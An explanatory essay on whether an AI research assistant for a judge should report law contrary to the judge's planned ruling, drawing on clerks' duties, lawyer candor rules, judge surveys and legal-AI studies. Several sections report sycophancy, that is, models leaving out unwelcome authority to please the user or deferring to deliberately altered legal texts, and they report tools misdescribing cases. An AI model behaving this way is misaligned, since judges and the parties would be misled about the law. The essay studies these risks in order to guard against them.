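# Should an AI research assistant tell a judge when it disagrees?

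## What a judge's research assistant does and what candor it owes

Judges decide disputes by applying law to facts, and most of them have help. Lawyers for each side argue for the result their client wants. Assistants on the judge's own staff look up the law, summarise the lawyers' filings and write first drafts. In the federal courts of the United States, these assistants are mostly law clerks, typically recent law graduates who work for one judge for a year or two before going into practice. Judges and clerks now also give some of this work to language models, AI systems that produce text in response to written requests.

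A court's AI research assistant is a language model that researches, summarises or drafts for a judge, who alone decides. Its work becomes delicate when the judge already leans towards one result and the research supports another. Candor then means telling the judge what bears on the decision, even if it is unwelcome. Language models have a known tendency, which researchers call sycophancy, to agree with the user at the expense of accuracy. The question of what an assistant owes a judge predates AI, and courts and bar associations have long had answers to it for human assistants.

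### From the briefs to the ruling

A dispute reaches the judge mostly in writing. Each party files a brief, a written argument in which it gives its account of the facts and cites the statutes and earlier decisions in its favour. The immediate question often comes in a motion, which is a request for a ruling. In a motion to dismiss, for instance, a party asks the judge to end all or part of the case without a trial.

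Briefs are written to favor one side, so someone in the judge's office ("chambers") has to check them. The Federal Judicial Center's *Law Clerk Handbook* (2020), written for new clerks by the federal courts' education and research agency, gives this work to the clerk. The clerk verifies that the authorities in the briefs are relevant and the citations accurate, and searches independently for controlling precedent that the lawyers on both sides have missed. The independent search is most likely to put a clerk at odds with a judge, because it can turn up law that nobody in the case has argued about.

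The clerk usually reports the results in writing. A bench memo is a private memorandum that sets out the issues and law of a case for the judge before the decision. The Federal Judicial Center describes a memo of a page or two for use at oral argument, which mainly summarizes the briefs and also lists points that the lawyers should clear up. Some chambers want much more. In *Peek Behind the Curtain*, Judge Callahan of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, wrote that her four clerks read the briefs, examine the record and consult research guides from the court's staff attorneys before they write the memo.

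After the memo, the clerk drafts the opinion. Georgetown Law's *In Chambers Effective Writing Tips for the Judicial Interns and Law Clerks* (2025) gives the example of a clerk who starts with an outline and gets the judge's comments on it before going further. The Federal Judicial Center likewise has clerks discuss the structure, reasoning and result with the judge before drafting. This gives a clerk with doubts an obvious time to raise them, while it is still easy to change course.

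Nearly all federal district judges delegate much of their legal research and drafting to clerks. Peppers, Giles and Tainer-Parkins (2008), in *Inside Judicial Chambers*, surveyed these judges, who run the trial courts, in 2006 and received 311 replies from about 956 judges. Clerks did legal research for 99% of respondents and drafted memoranda and orders on dispositive motions, which can end a case, for 97%. The researchers had expected wide variation between chambers and did not find it. They did not ask whether judges first told clerks which way an order should come out, so the figures don't show how much of the deciding judges delegate along with the writing. The judiciary's ethics committee has long taken the possibility of influence seriously. In an opinion reproduced in the Federal Judicial Center's *Maintaining the Public Trust*, the committee observed that clerks' work "may have direct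 input into a judicial decision".

### Binding, persuasive and contrary authority

Lawyers call a source of law an authority. Binding authority is a statute or higher-court decision that the judge must follow. The judge may also follow persuasive authority, such as a ruling from another state or a scholarly treatise, but does not have to.

A decision can bind one court and be only persuasive in another. A published opinion of a federal court of appeals binds the district courts in its circuit, the region it covers, and later panels of the same appeals court ordinarily follow it too. A district judge in another circuit may consider it and still rule the other way. The Federal Judicial Center points out to clerks that a state court's ruling on procedure usually does not bind a federal court, but its ruling on substance may do so when the federal court is hearing a dispute under state law.

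Only the holding of a binding decision, the point the court had to settle to decide the case, binds later courts. The court's other remarks are called dicta. A later court may also have overruled or narrowed the decision. Clerks therefore run each important case through a citator, a database tool that lists how later courts have treated it, and check whether decisions within their own circuit conflict. When a language model labels a case "binding", the label implies that the relevant point is part of the holding, that it is still good law, and that no decision within the circuit conflicts with it. Any of these can be wrong.

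Contrary authority is law, binding or persuasive, that goes against the result the judge is considering. Unlike the other two labels, this one depends on the judge's provisional view, so if the judge changes direction, a contrary case becomes a supporting one. A helper who does not know which way the judge leans can only set out the law on both sides, but one who does know could leave out the contrary authority.

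### What judges expect when a clerk disagrees

The Federal Judicial Center tells clerks that "respect does not mean subservience" and that they should not be afraid to disagree with the judge when asked for their opinion. It adds that most judges expect and invite their clerks to question their views, partly to hear other viewpoints and partly to train the clerks in legal decision-making.

Clerks give their opinion "when asked", but they must supply the relevant law without being asked. They must always provide the relevant arguments and precedents from all points of view, and when their own circuit publishes an opinion that bears on a pending case, they must bring it to the judge's attention immediately. The Federal Judicial Center also warns against skewing research to lead the judge towards the result the clerk prefers. That warning is aimed at clerks who push their own views, but a clerk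 who leaves out research to please the judge also breaks the instruction to cover every side.

Guidance is less settled on whether a memo should end with the clerk's own recommendation. For bench memos, the Federal Judicial Center lists the clerk's views only "if requested by the judge", and notes that some judges want none and others discourage firm conclusions until after argument and thorough research. For memos on trial-court motions, it lists a recommended disposition as a usual feature. Georgetown Law's *The Bench Memorandum* (2018) assumes that a bench memo will recommend a result. These sources set no general default for an AI assistant. The judge's stated preference should govern whether it volunteers a view on the outcome, but not whether it reports the law.

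Once the judge has decided, a clerk who disagrees must stop arguing and carry out the judge's instructions "with the utmost fidelity", even if that means drafting an opinion the clerk thinks is wrong. This is because the judge is responsible for the decision. As one judge quoted by the Federal Judicial Center put it, "it was I who took the oath of office." The clerk must also keep the disagreement within chambers, since clerks may not comment on the judge's views to outsiders, though they may report misconduct.

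Judges' own accounts mostly fit this pattern. *Law Clerk Selection and Diversity*, a *Harvard Law Review* article, draws on interviews with fifty sitting judges of the federal courts of appeals. One Republican appointee guessed that most of his or her clerks were well to the left, and welcomed it. The judge wanted to hear their views and wanted them to report what the law is, but made clear who would decide. A Democratic appointee looked for an open mind and a willingness "to effectuate what I want once a decision has been made". Twelve of the fifty sought ideological contrast or variety in their clerks. But one judge remarked that judges do not want to fight with their clerks, and that clerks whose past activities clash with a judge's philosophy will have a hard time.

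These interviews were about hiring, so the evidence on disagreement is incidental, and it comes from the people with the power in the relationship. Two of the three researchers were judges, which gives some weight to their observation that most people who work for federal judges, or appear before them, are reluctant to give them critical feedback. The survey by Peppers and colleagues is little help here. Only 3% of their district judges mentioned using clerks as sounding boards, but the real share is surely higher, because the questionnaire did not list that task and the judges had to think of it themselves under "other duties". Nobody appears to have measured how often clerks tell a judge something unwelcome, or how often they keep it to themselves.

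### The advocate's duty to disclose adverse law

Lawyers who argue before a court have a duty of candor of their own, narrower and better enforced. It appears in the Model Rules of Professional Conduct, which the American Bar Association (ABA) drafts and which states adopt in their own versions. As the ABA Journal's *Lawyers have a duty to disclose adverse legal authority* explained in 2019, Model Rule 3.3(a)(2) forbids a lawyer knowingly to withhold an authority from the court when four things are true:

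- the authority comes from the controlling jurisdiction;
- it is directly adverse to the client's position;
- the lawyer knows of it;
- opposing counsel has not disclosed it.

The ABA's first ethics code, in 1908, called for candor and fairness before the court. In 1935 its ethics committee concluded that this required lawyers to disclose adverse decisions that the other side had missed, though they could then argue that the decisions were unsound or did not fit the case. In 1949 the committee proposed a broader test, whether the overlooked decision is one "which the court should clearly consider in deciding the case". According to a comment to the modern rule, the duty to disclose exists because legal argument is a discussion meant to determine which legal premises properly apply to the case.

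This duty is limited because the lawyer also owes loyalty to the client. The version the Nebraska Judicial Branch publishes does not require an advocate to give "a disinterested exposition of the law". When asked whether lawyers must also report rulings by courts of equal or lower rank, the North Carolina State Bar answered that the duty covers authority that controls the particular tribunal. The rule also applies only to lawyers who act "knowingly", so a lawyer who never found the case is excused. Susan Saab Fortney, a professor of legal ethics, told the ABA Journal that knowledge is hard to prove. In some published cases, however, the lawyer would have had difficulty denying it. In *State v. Tyler* (2001), an Alaska court noted that a defence lawyer had failed to cite a leading decision from a case in which he had been the attorney.

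None of this binds software. The rule applies to lawyers, and the bodies that enforce it discipline lawyers. A language model has no licence and no client. A comment to the rule limits it to lawyers representing a client. *Candor in Context*, an ABA book, disputes that limit in its discussion of the neighbouring ban on false statements, and finds good reasons to hold lawyers to candor in whatever capacity they appear. Even on that wider reading, the duty falls on lawyers appearing before a tribunal, so it doesn't cover a law clerk writing a memo for the judge either. The rule can still reach a lawyer who uses an assistant, because once the assistant has shown that lawyer a directly adverse controlling case, the lawyer knows of it.

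Rule 3.3(a)(2) is therefore the wrong standard for a judge's assistant, because its exceptions protect a client and the assistant has none. The clerk's duty is a closer model, and it is broader. It covers persuasive authority, requires the clerk to search for relevant cases, and applies whether or not a case directly hurts one side. The analogy is weaker on enforcement. A clerk is the judge's employee and is bound by a code of conduct, and about a fifth of the judges whom Peppers and colleagues surveyed had fired a clerk. No comparable discipline applies to a language model, so any candor it shows has to come from the company that built it, the instructions that chambers give it, and the guidance on AI that courts have begun to issue.

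### How far judges already use AI

The best figures come from *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026), a Northwestern University survey. In December 2025, the researchers sent a questionnaire to a random sample of 502 of the 1,738 active federal judges, drawn in proportion to the numbers of bankruptcy, magistrate, district and appeals judges. Of those sampled, 112 (22.3%) responded.

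Of those judges, 61.6% had used at least one of the listed AI tools in their judicial work, but few used them often: 5.4% daily, 17% weekly, 19.6% monthly and 19.6% rarely. LawNext, a legal technology news site, gives the margin of error as about nine percentage points. Among bankruptcy judges, 32.2% used AI at least weekly, compared with 13.9% of district judges. Only six appeals judges replied, too few to draw conclusions about them.

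Judges favored tools in legal databases they already knew. 38.4% reported some use of the AI research functions in Westlaw, a large commercial database of cases and statutes, and 28.6% reported some use of ChatGPT, the next most common tool. Legal research was by far the most common task.

| Task | Share of judges who use AI for it |
|---|---|
| Legal research | 30.0% |
| Reviewing documents | 15.5% |
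| Informing decisions | 4.5% |
| Editing documents filed in cases | 2.7% |
| Drafting documents filed in cases | 1.8% |
| Making decisions | 1.8% |

The last row represents two judges. Clerks and other staff seem to use AI somewhat more than the judges do, with 39.8% of judges reporting that others in their chambers used it for legal research. Jaitley and colleagues suspect the true figure is higher because judges may not know what their staff do, as several respondents wrote. A third of the judges permit or encourage AI use in chambers, 20.4% formally prohibit it, 17.6% discourage it without banning it, and 24.1% have no official policy.

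The survey's figures are less precise than their decimal places imply. Fifteen judges said they do not use AI in their work, although they had reported using one of the AI tools a few questions earlier. They may have forgotten, or they may not think of a search feature in a familiar database as AI. Judges with strong feelings about the subject may also have been more likely to reply. The survey is from December 2025, so it is already a year old, and the field changes every month.

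Still, the pattern bears directly on candor, because judges mainly use AI for research, where contrary authority either comes to light or doesn't, and hardly at all for writing opinions. One respondent described asking it a broad, open-ended question to find the right precedent. A judge who asks in that way has given the assistant little to agree or disagree with. The questionnaire did not list testing a ruling the judge already had in mind as a task, so the survey does not measure how many judges come to the assistant after settling on a result, needing only citations. Reliability was also a worry. One clerk who had finished a memo asked an AI tool, out of curiosity, to write on the same question, and 10 of the 11 cases in its version did not exist.

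### What a judge and an assistant can disagree about

"The assistant disagrees with the judge" can describe quite different situations, and what the assistant should do depends on which one it is in.

The assistant and the judge may disagree about what the law is, such as whether a filing deadline keeps running while the injured person is in hospital. The answer, if there is one, is in statutes and decisions that the judge can read. When binding authority settles the question, a judge who rules the other way makes an error that an appeals court can reverse. The judge can easily check the assistant's contribution, and the assistant's own opinion hardly matters, because the authority determines the answer.

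The judge and the assistant may also agree on the rule but differ over how it applies to the facts. The Federal Judicial Center observes that on many motions the legal standard is fairly clear and the difficulty lies in applying it. The assistant can point to a page of testimony or an earlier case with similar facts, but the judge may reasonably read it differently.

Finally, the law sometimes leaves a choice to the judge's discretion, such as whether to grant a lawyer two more weeks or which sentence to impose within a permitted range. An appeals court will usually ask only whether the judge abused that discretion, a standard that Georgetown Law uses as one way of framing an issue in a bench memo. If the judge refuses the two weeks and the assistant would have granted them, the assistant has not found a mistake. But it may have something useful to report if the judge has overlooked a factor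 that the law requires judges to weigh.

These categories can be hard to tell apart in practice. Whether the law leaves a choice is itself a question of law, so a judge who believes a matter is discretionary when a binding decision has removed the discretion is mistaken about the law. An assistant that treated this mistake as a difference of preference would stay silent when it should speak up. If it instead presented a mere preference as a legal error, it would waste the judge's attention and put pressure on a decision that belongs to the judge.

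### An invented case: the late claim

In an invented case, a man is injured and files a claim for damages 14 months later. The statute allows one year. The record shows, and nobody disputes, that he spent three of those months in hospital. The defendant moves to dismiss the claim as late. The judge has read both briefs, plans to grant the motion, and asks the assistant for cases that support dismissing a claim filed after the one-year limit.

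Courts often dismiss late claims, and an assistant can fill a page with accurate citations in seconds.

In version A, a higher court whose decisions bind this judge has held that the one-year limit pauses during a hospital stay. Neither side cited the decision. Without the three months in hospital, only 11 months count, so the claim was in time and the planned dismissal would be wrong. The disagreement is about what the law is, and it has an answer. The claimant's lawyer had every reason to cite the decision and evidently missed it. Rule 3.3(a)(2) required the defendant's lawyer to disclose it only if he knew of it. A clerk who found it would have to show it to the judge, even though the judge asked only for support.

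In version B, no binding authority exists. The only two decisions on hospital stays come from courts elsewhere. One paused the limit, and the other refused to on nearly the same facts. The question is again what the law is, but the judge may lawfully follow either court. If the assistant finds the first decision better reasoned, it has an opinion but has not found an error. Neither lawyer has to disclose the decision that hurts his client, because it does not bind this court. The clerk's instruction to cover all points of view still applies to both decisions. An assistant that took the request literally would provide only the refusal, correctly cited, and the judge would have no way of knowing that another court had decided differently.

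## Finding and reporting contrary authority

In both versions of the late claim, the judge learns of the contrary decision only if the assistant finds it and reports it. Most AI research tools for lawyers first retrieve passages from a database of statutes and cases, then use a language model to write an answer based on them. This method, called retrieval-augmented generation, lets the model work from the text of the law instead of from what it retained in training. But if the retrieval step misses a decision, the answer usually won't mention it.

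### The query

The assistant first turns the judge's request into a search query. *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (2026), a study of a search tool for defence lawyers, describes the main search methods. Keyword search scores documents by the words they share with the query. Embedding search converts the query and every paragraph into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and returns the paragraphs whose numbers are closest to the query's. In agentic search, a model runs several searches in a row, rewording the query and following up what it finds. Embedding search was enough for most of the defenders' queries. Keyword-style queries had the highest rate of unhelpful results, at 38%.

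Keyword and embedding search both look for text that resembles the query, so the wording of the request matters. If the assistant passes the judge's request in the late claim to the search tool unchanged, it will get opinions in which courts dismissed late claims. The binding decision in version A concerns hospital stays and let a claim go ahead, so it shares little with the query, and the search misses it even though it followed the judge's request.

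To search well, the assistant has to work out the legal issue first. For *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested three commercial research tools in the spring of 2024. When they asked whether a court should grant an airline's motion to dismiss a suit over a fatal plane crash, one tool, Ask Practical Law AI, retrieved material on motions to dismiss in bankruptcy and patent cases, although the real issue was negligence. In the late claim, the real issue is whether the time limit pauses. The judge's request doesn't mention this, so the assistant has to notice the three months in hospital in the record.

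No published study appears to measure how much a request for "supporting cases" narrows the results. The nearest evidence comes from Magesh and colleagues, who asked legal research tools 202 questions, 22 of which rested on a mistaken view of the law. The tools mostly handled these 22 well. For example, when asked for a case showing that negligent government action can violate due process rights, Lexis+ AI answered that only intentional action can. Agreement with the user's mistake contributed to 6% of that tool's hallucinated answers and to none of Westlaw's. This is encouraging, but the judge's request differs from those questions because it contains no false premise for the assistant to correct. Many courts have dismissed late claims, so an honest answer can give the judge the cases requested.

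The remedy is to search twice more, once on the neutral question (does the one-year limit pause while the claimant is in hospital?) and once for the opposite result. Some vendors already advertise something similar. *Courts will use AI to decide cases. Then what?* (Ehrlich, 2026) describes a Westlaw tool that writes research memos with arguments and cases on both sides, and another that lists relevant authority neither party cited. The descriptions come from Westlaw's marketing, so they don't show how often the tools find the right case.

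### The ranking of passages

A search usually matches far more passages than the model can use, so the tool ranks them and keeps the top few. *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (2026) argues that textual similarity is the wrong basis for ranking legal passages, because a passage can closely match a query and still be out of date or incomplete. Twenty trial-court dismissals that closely match the judge's wording can also push a single higher-court decision off the list, even though that decision outweighs all of them.

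*Legal-R1* (2026), which describes a research system for criminal cases, identifies the same weakness. A search based on similarity alone may return cases from low-ranking courts, or cases that all had the same outcome. The system therefore scores each precedent on the court's authority as well as on relevance, and selects for variety in the sentences imposed. It adapts maximal marginal relevance, a 1998 method that picks documents one at a time and marks down any that resemble those already picked. In version B, this kind of ranking would favour the decision that paused the limit, because its outcome differs from the others'.

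Ranking may also favour cases that other courts cite often. A recent higher-court decision could then rank low because it has few citations, even though it is already binding. There is little evidence of this bias in legal tools. The Bologna researchers whose experiment appears below assert it, but they rely on work by Algaba and colleagues that tested references in scientific papers.

Research on statutes shows more clearly how much a search can miss. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) tested commercial tools that survey the law of all fifty states on 1,647 yes-or-no questions about state unemployment insurance law. The correct answers came from a survey that government lawyers had compiled over several months. Lexis+ AI answered 64% of the questions correctly but found only 29% of the provisions on the lawyers' list. Westlaw AI found 91% of the provisions, but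 half of its "yes" answers were wrong, and its overall accuracy was 58%.

These scores should be read with care. Westlaw accepted only 300 characters per query, so the researchers had to cut the background they supplied. The government's list was also incomplete. On one question, the lawyers named ten states and missed five others that the researchers' own tool found. Correcting such omissions raised that tool's accuracy from 83% to 92%, but the researchers did not make the same corrections for the commercial tools. Careful human research misses law too, so a judge should not take silence from a clerk or an assistant as proof that no contrary authority exists.

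Some tests can't detect when a search misses an important case. *TriBench-Ko* (2026), a benchmark of judicial tasks, has the model pick the pertinent cases from a set that a search has already retrieved. A model can get a perfect score on that task even if the search missed the case that matters.

### The check that a case is still good law

The text of an overruled case doesn't show that it was overruled, because the overruling is in a later opinion. The commercial citators Shepard's, KeyCite and BCite employ editors who read later decisions and flag the earlier cases they affect. *Validate Your Authority* (Demir and Canbaz, 2026) cites comparisons from 2000 and 2018 in which these services missed or mislabelled a substantial share of negative treatments.

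Language models can do part of this work, but they make errors. Demir and Canbaz gave several models the paragraphs in which a later court discussed an earlier case, and asked them to classify how the later court treated it. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, chose an acceptable category for 79.1% of 239 pairs of cases. It identified 21 of the 30 pairs in which the earlier case had lost its force.

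Zhang, Savelka and Ashley (2025), in *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?*, set a harder task. They gave models a full US Supreme Court opinion, typically about 17,600 words, and asked which earlier case or cases it overruled. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered fully in 73% of 236 instances and GPT-5 in 71%. GPT-5 did better on overrulings since 1954 (82%) than on the 17 from before 1882 (35%). When the researchers named both cases and asked whether one had overruled the other, GPT-5 wrongly answered no 55 times. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered "unknown" more often than GPT-5 did, 131 times in all. Newer models have replaced those tested, and a working assistant can consult a citator instead of relying on its own reading.

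The good-law check can also reveal contrary authority. Suppose that in version A, before the higher court ruled, some lower courts had refused to pause the limit for hospital stays. A search for supporting cases would find their decisions, and a citator should flag them. The flag leads to the binding decision, even if the original query missed it.

Magesh and colleagues found legal research tools that presented overruled law as current. Lexis+ AI described a rule from a California case, *Arturo D.*, as good law and cited *People v. Lopez* for it, although *Lopez* overruled *Arturo D.* Westlaw's tool repeatedly stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. The researchers suspected that the tool added citations after writing the text and left out any with a red flag, which would have removed the warning but left the overruled rule in the answer.

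### The written answer

Even when the model receives the right passage, its answer may misdescribe it. Magesh and colleagues counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support the claim. The three commercial tools hallucinated on between 17% and 33% of the questions, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research had the highest rate. In one answer, it reported that the Supreme Court treats a lender who receives the collateral for a fraudulent loan as having got back part of the money, when the Court had held the opposite. Such an error is especially harmful to a judge because it presents a contrary case as a supporting one, with a real citation.

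Those figures come from tools that predate CoCounsel and Protégé, the products that Westlaw and Lexis released in 2025, as LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* pointed out. But the problem has continued. A public defender interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) said that the Westlaw and Lexis tools often cite cases for principles those cases do not contain. Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, reports that a public tracker of AI errors in court lists 2,203 matters, some of them involving judges' own orders. In 933, someone had cited a real authority for a point it does not support. The tracker counts only errors that were discovered, so it does not give an error rate.

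Demir also tested what models do when the right authority is missing. He used 5,314 passages from American court opinions, each with the description of a cited case's holding removed. The model had to choose the right holding from five options or answer that none fitted. In 1,670 items, he replaced the right holding with a similar one from another case, so "none" was correct. The six text-generating models still picked a holding in 38% to 86% of these items. They were mostly small, cheap models on low reasoning settings, so the strongest current systems may do better.

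In the same experiment, the most careful system was Jev, a model that returns probabilities instead of text. It picked a wrong holding in 30% of the altered items, but it also answered "none" in 26% of the items that included the right holding. Demir halved wrong citations by accepting a text-generating model's answer only when a probability model agreed. A person reviewed the disagreements, and chambers could add the same review before a citation reaches the judge.

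Other recent results are more favourable. Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) tested three legal AI products, ChatGPT and a group of lawyers on 200 American legal research questions. According to LawSites' *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025), the four AI products scored within four points of each other and were more accurate than the lawyers. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* noted that the largest vendors were absent, so the result is little evidence about the Westlaw tools that judges use most. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a review of the field, found few such tests and observed that each covers particular tools on a particular task at one time. Their results therefore can't be compared to show a trend. AI tools may well answer an ordinary research question better than a lawyer does, but none of these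 tests checked whether a tool asked for one side of an argument also presented the other.

### When the documents are wrong: the Bologna study

The documents a judge's assistant works from can also be unreliable. A brief may misstate a statute, an excerpt may omit an exception, and a database may hold an old version of a regulation. *Sycophants in the Courtroom* (Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues, ACL 2026) tested how models handle misleading legal texts.

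LEGAL-LINK-EU is a set of 1,127 multiple-choice questions built from the official database of European Union law. Each question concerns how one legal act affects another, for instance by repealing it, correcting it or extending its validity. The set covers seven such relations, with 161 questions on each. Each question has one right answer and three wrong ones, so guessing would score about 25%.

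Each model answered the questions under three conditions. In the first, it had no documents and relied on what it had learned in training. In the second, it had the correct texts of both acts. In the third, it had texts in which another model had changed dates, exceptions or the relation between provisions so as to lead the reader to a wrong answer without stating it. The instructions warned that details might be incomplete or misleading.

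One question concerns two regulations from 1983 on catches of saithe and herring. The newer regulation replaced the rules for saithe, but an older one still governed herring. The altered version added the word "UNIFORM" to the title, inserted a clause applying the new regulation to all fishing voyages, and moved the herring provisions elsewhere. These changes made the wrong answer, that the new regulation governed both fish, look right.

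| Model | No documents | Correct documents | Altered documents | Citation Sycophancy Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.5% | 97.5% | 14.0% | 0.03 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 62.6% | 92.5% | 13.4% | 0.09 |
| Qwen-3 8B | 50.1% | 86.1% | 20.3% | 0.17 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 46.7% | 68.0% | 31.8% | 0.47 |

Correct documents helped every model, and altered ones made every model in the table except Llama-3.1 score worse than guessing. Gemini 2.5 Flash got 70.5% right with no documents, so the altered text must have made it miss many questions it would otherwise have got right. It did worst where one act implicitly repealed another, falling from 98.8% to 4.7%. Altering even a fifth of the text cut GPT-OSS 20B's score from 88.4% to 35.7%.

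The Citation Sycophancy Index summarises the drop from correct to altered documents. If G is the share of right answers with correct documents and C the share with altered ones, the index is

1 − (G − C) / (1 − C).

For Gemini 2.5 Flash this gives 1 − (0.975 − 0.140) / (1 − 0.140), or about 0.03. Despite the index's name, a lower value means the model follows the altered text more. Two companion indices use the same form. The Grounding Inefficiency Index compares results with correct documents to results with none, and is low when the model uses the documents well. The Parametric Override Index compares results with no documents to results with altered ones, and is low when the altered text overrides what the model learned in training.

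Molfetta and colleagues conclude that larger models defer more to false authority, but their index supports this less well than it seems to. The formula simplifies to (1 − G) / (1 − C), the error rate with correct documents divided by the error rate with altered ones, so a model can score as more resistant by making more mistakes when the documents are correct. Llama-3.1 gets 0.47 largely because it was wrong 32% of the time with correct documents. With Gemini's 2.5% error rate on those and the same results on altered documents, its index would have been about 0.04. The raw scores are a safer guide, and they do show Llama-3.1 resisting altered documents better than the larger models, though it still failed on two questions out of three.

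The researchers also argue that law is more exposed to this problem than medicine, which they tested in the same way, but their results are mixed. The two GPT-OSS models answered more than half of the medical questions correctly despite altered texts, but four of the seven models did worse in medicine than in law.

The study has other limits. Answering multiple-choice questions is very different from writing a research memo, and the models could exploit the format. On other legal tests in the study, they often scored higher when given only the answer options, without the question, than when the right choice was "none of the provided options is correct". A language model wrote both the questions and the alterations, and real legal databases do not contain texts edited to deceive. The models used little reasoning effort, and newer ones have since replaced them. The 14% therefore does not estimate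 how often a current assistant would mislead a judge.

The researchers use "sycophancy" to mean deference to documents rather than to a person, which is separate from how a model responds to baseless pushback from a user. But the experiment identifies a danger for chambers. If a brief misquotes the statute on late claims and the assistant relies on the brief for the statute's text, it may find no contrary authority because the misquotation left it out. The assistant should take the text of the law from an official source, never from a party's filing, and tell the judge where the two differ.

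### A reporting rule by rank of authority

An assistant can miss or omit contrary authority at any stage of its research, so requiring it to report such authority does little unless the assistant must also look for it. It should search for authority on both sides even when the judge asks about only one. What it reports should depend on the rank of the authority it finds.

| What the search finds | What the assistant reports |
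|---|---|
| Binding authority against the planned result | Always, at the top of the answer |
| Contrary authority that may or may not be binding | Always, with the reason for the doubt |
| Persuasive authority that could change the result | The strongest example, next to the supporting cases |
| Persuasive authority that could not change the result | Nothing, unless the judge asks |
| No contrary authority | That it found none, and where it searched |

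The assistant must always report contrary binding authority because the judge has to follow it. If the assistant leaves it out, the judge may make an error that only an appeal can correct, at the parties' expense. Reporting it takes a few lines. Like a clerk, the assistant must report it even if the judge asks only for supporting cases.

The assistant should report persuasive decisions only if they could change the result. On a question that courts face often, there may be hundreds of decisions from other jurisdictions on each side, and a full list would bury the few that matter. A persuasive decision could change the result if no binding authority settles the question, the decision addresses the same question on comparable facts, and no later court has overturned it. If several decisions meet this test and use similar reasoning, the assistant can describe the best one and say how many others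 there are.

One objection is that this filter gives the assistant room to please the judge. A model that tends to agree with its user could decide that an awkward case would not have changed anything. The test must therefore depend on the case's legal question, facts and later history, not on whether the judge is likely to be persuaded. When it is unclear whether a case passes the test, the assistant should report it in a single line, which a judge who already knows the case can read in a few seconds.

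The rule also has to guard against false reports, since a model that misreads a supporting case can misread a contrary one. For each contrary authority, the assistant should name the court and the date, quote the sentence that states the holding, and give the citator's result. The judge or a clerk can then check the point in a minute or two. If the assistant can't find a sentence to quote, it should not call the case contrary authority.

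### The rule applied to the late claim

In version A, the assistant searches for supporting cases as requested and lists several dismissals. Following the rule, it then goes back to the record, finds the three months in hospital, and searches for whether the limit pauses. It finds the higher court's decision and confirms that the point about hospital stays was part of the holding and that no later court has overruled it.

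The assistant starts its answer with that decision and quotes the holding. It adds that the claim was therefore filed in time and that neither party cited the case. It then lists the dismissals the judge asked for and notes that any that refused to pause the time limit for a hospital stay are no longer good law. Because the decision is new to the case, the parties may have a right to respond before the judge relies on it.

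In version B, the decision that paused the limit is only persuasive, but it could change the outcome, so the assistant reports it alongside the decision refusing a pause, which the judge asked for. The assistant gives each court's reasons and states that the judge may follow either decision. It should not describe the planned dismissal as an error.

If a higher court whose decisions bind this judge had already refused to pause the limit for hospital stays, the assistant could leave out the contrary ruling from elsewhere, because it could not change the result.

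## How much the assistant's disagreement is worth and how to state uncertainty

When the assistant quotes a binding holding, the judge can read the decision, so the assistant's general reliability hardly matters. Often, though, the assistant can offer only its own conclusion, such as that one of the two hospital decisions in version B is better reasoned. The judge then has to decide how strongly that conclusion suggests the judge is wrong. This depends on how often the assistant objects when the judge is wrong and how often when the judge is right. Both rates vary with the kind of question.

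### Experiments that gave models and judges the same case

The closest evidence comes from two experiments first run on judges and then repeated on language models. *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026) repeats one of them, a simulated appeal from a war crimes conviction that Spamann and Klöhn had run on 31 US federal judges. The defendant was a senior officer who had supported an army that committed atrocities. The legal question was whether aiding a crime requires help "specifically directed" at it. Some judges received an earlier appeals decision holding that it does not, which favoured upholding the conviction, and the rest received one holding that it does, which favoured reversal. The experimenters also varied the defendant's character, which they regarded as legally irrelevant. In one version he regretted the violence and later worked for reconciliation, and in the other he ridiculed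 the tribunal.

The judges responded to the defendant's character and not to the precedent, while GPT-4o, which decided each of the four versions 25 times, responded to the precedent and not to the character. The gap was widest when the precedent supported conviction and the defendant was sympathetic. In that version, GPT-4o upheld the conviction every time, while the judges upheld it about 40% of the time. Law students in an earlier run behaved much more like GPT-4o than like the judges.

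The human figures are rough because only 31 judges were spread over four versions. The precedent was persuasive, not binding. GPT-4o worked from summaries of the longest documents, which may have left out the cues about character. Posner and Saran repeated the test with other models and settings, and 12 of the 14 repeats were closer to the students' results than to the judges'. But four of the eight repeats in which the model read the full documents showed some effect of sympathy, and in one of those four the effect was in the opposite direction to the judges'.

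In one variation, which resembles the work of a judge's assistant, Posner and Saran told GPT-4o to act as a legal scholar and assess whether the trial court had decided correctly. As an appeal judge, GPT-4o had tended to uphold the conviction even when the precedent pointed to reversal. As a scholar, it disagreed with the trial court much more often in those cases, but its verdicts also began to vary with the defendant's character. Asking a model to check a ruling may therefore produce objections that asking it to decide the case would not, and some of those objections may rest on things that shouldn't matter, such as the defendant's character.

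In the second experiment in *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-5 a more ordinary dispute that Klerman and Spamann had put to 61 federal judges. A woman had suffered $750,000 worth of pain, disfigurement and similar harm in a car accident. Kansas capped such damages at $250,000 and Nebraska did not, so the outcome depended on which state's law applied. In some versions the case was in Wyoming, where a fixed rule applies the law of the state where the accident happened. In others it was in South Dakota, where a looser standard applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case, which the experimenters took to be the state where both parties lived.

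GPT-5 gave the answer the experimenters counted as correct in all 200 runs, while the judges gave it 52% of the time. Sympathy for either party made no significant difference to GPT-5 or the judges. Gemini 3 Pro also scored 100%, but two older models, GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Scout, scored 50%.

At face value, the judge was wrong every time GPT-5 and a judge disagreed in this experiment. But the judges had 50 minutes and no clerk and, more importantly, some of their "errors" may not have been errors. Under the South Dakota standard, a court must consider where the injury happened and where the parties' relationship was centred, as well as where they lived. One judge chose Kansas law for two people living in Nebraska because the rental, the accident and the medical treatment had all taken place in Kansas. Posner and Saran are not sure this choice was wrong. The judges matched GPT-5's perfect score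 in two of the four versions with the Wyoming rule, and in none with the South Dakota standard.

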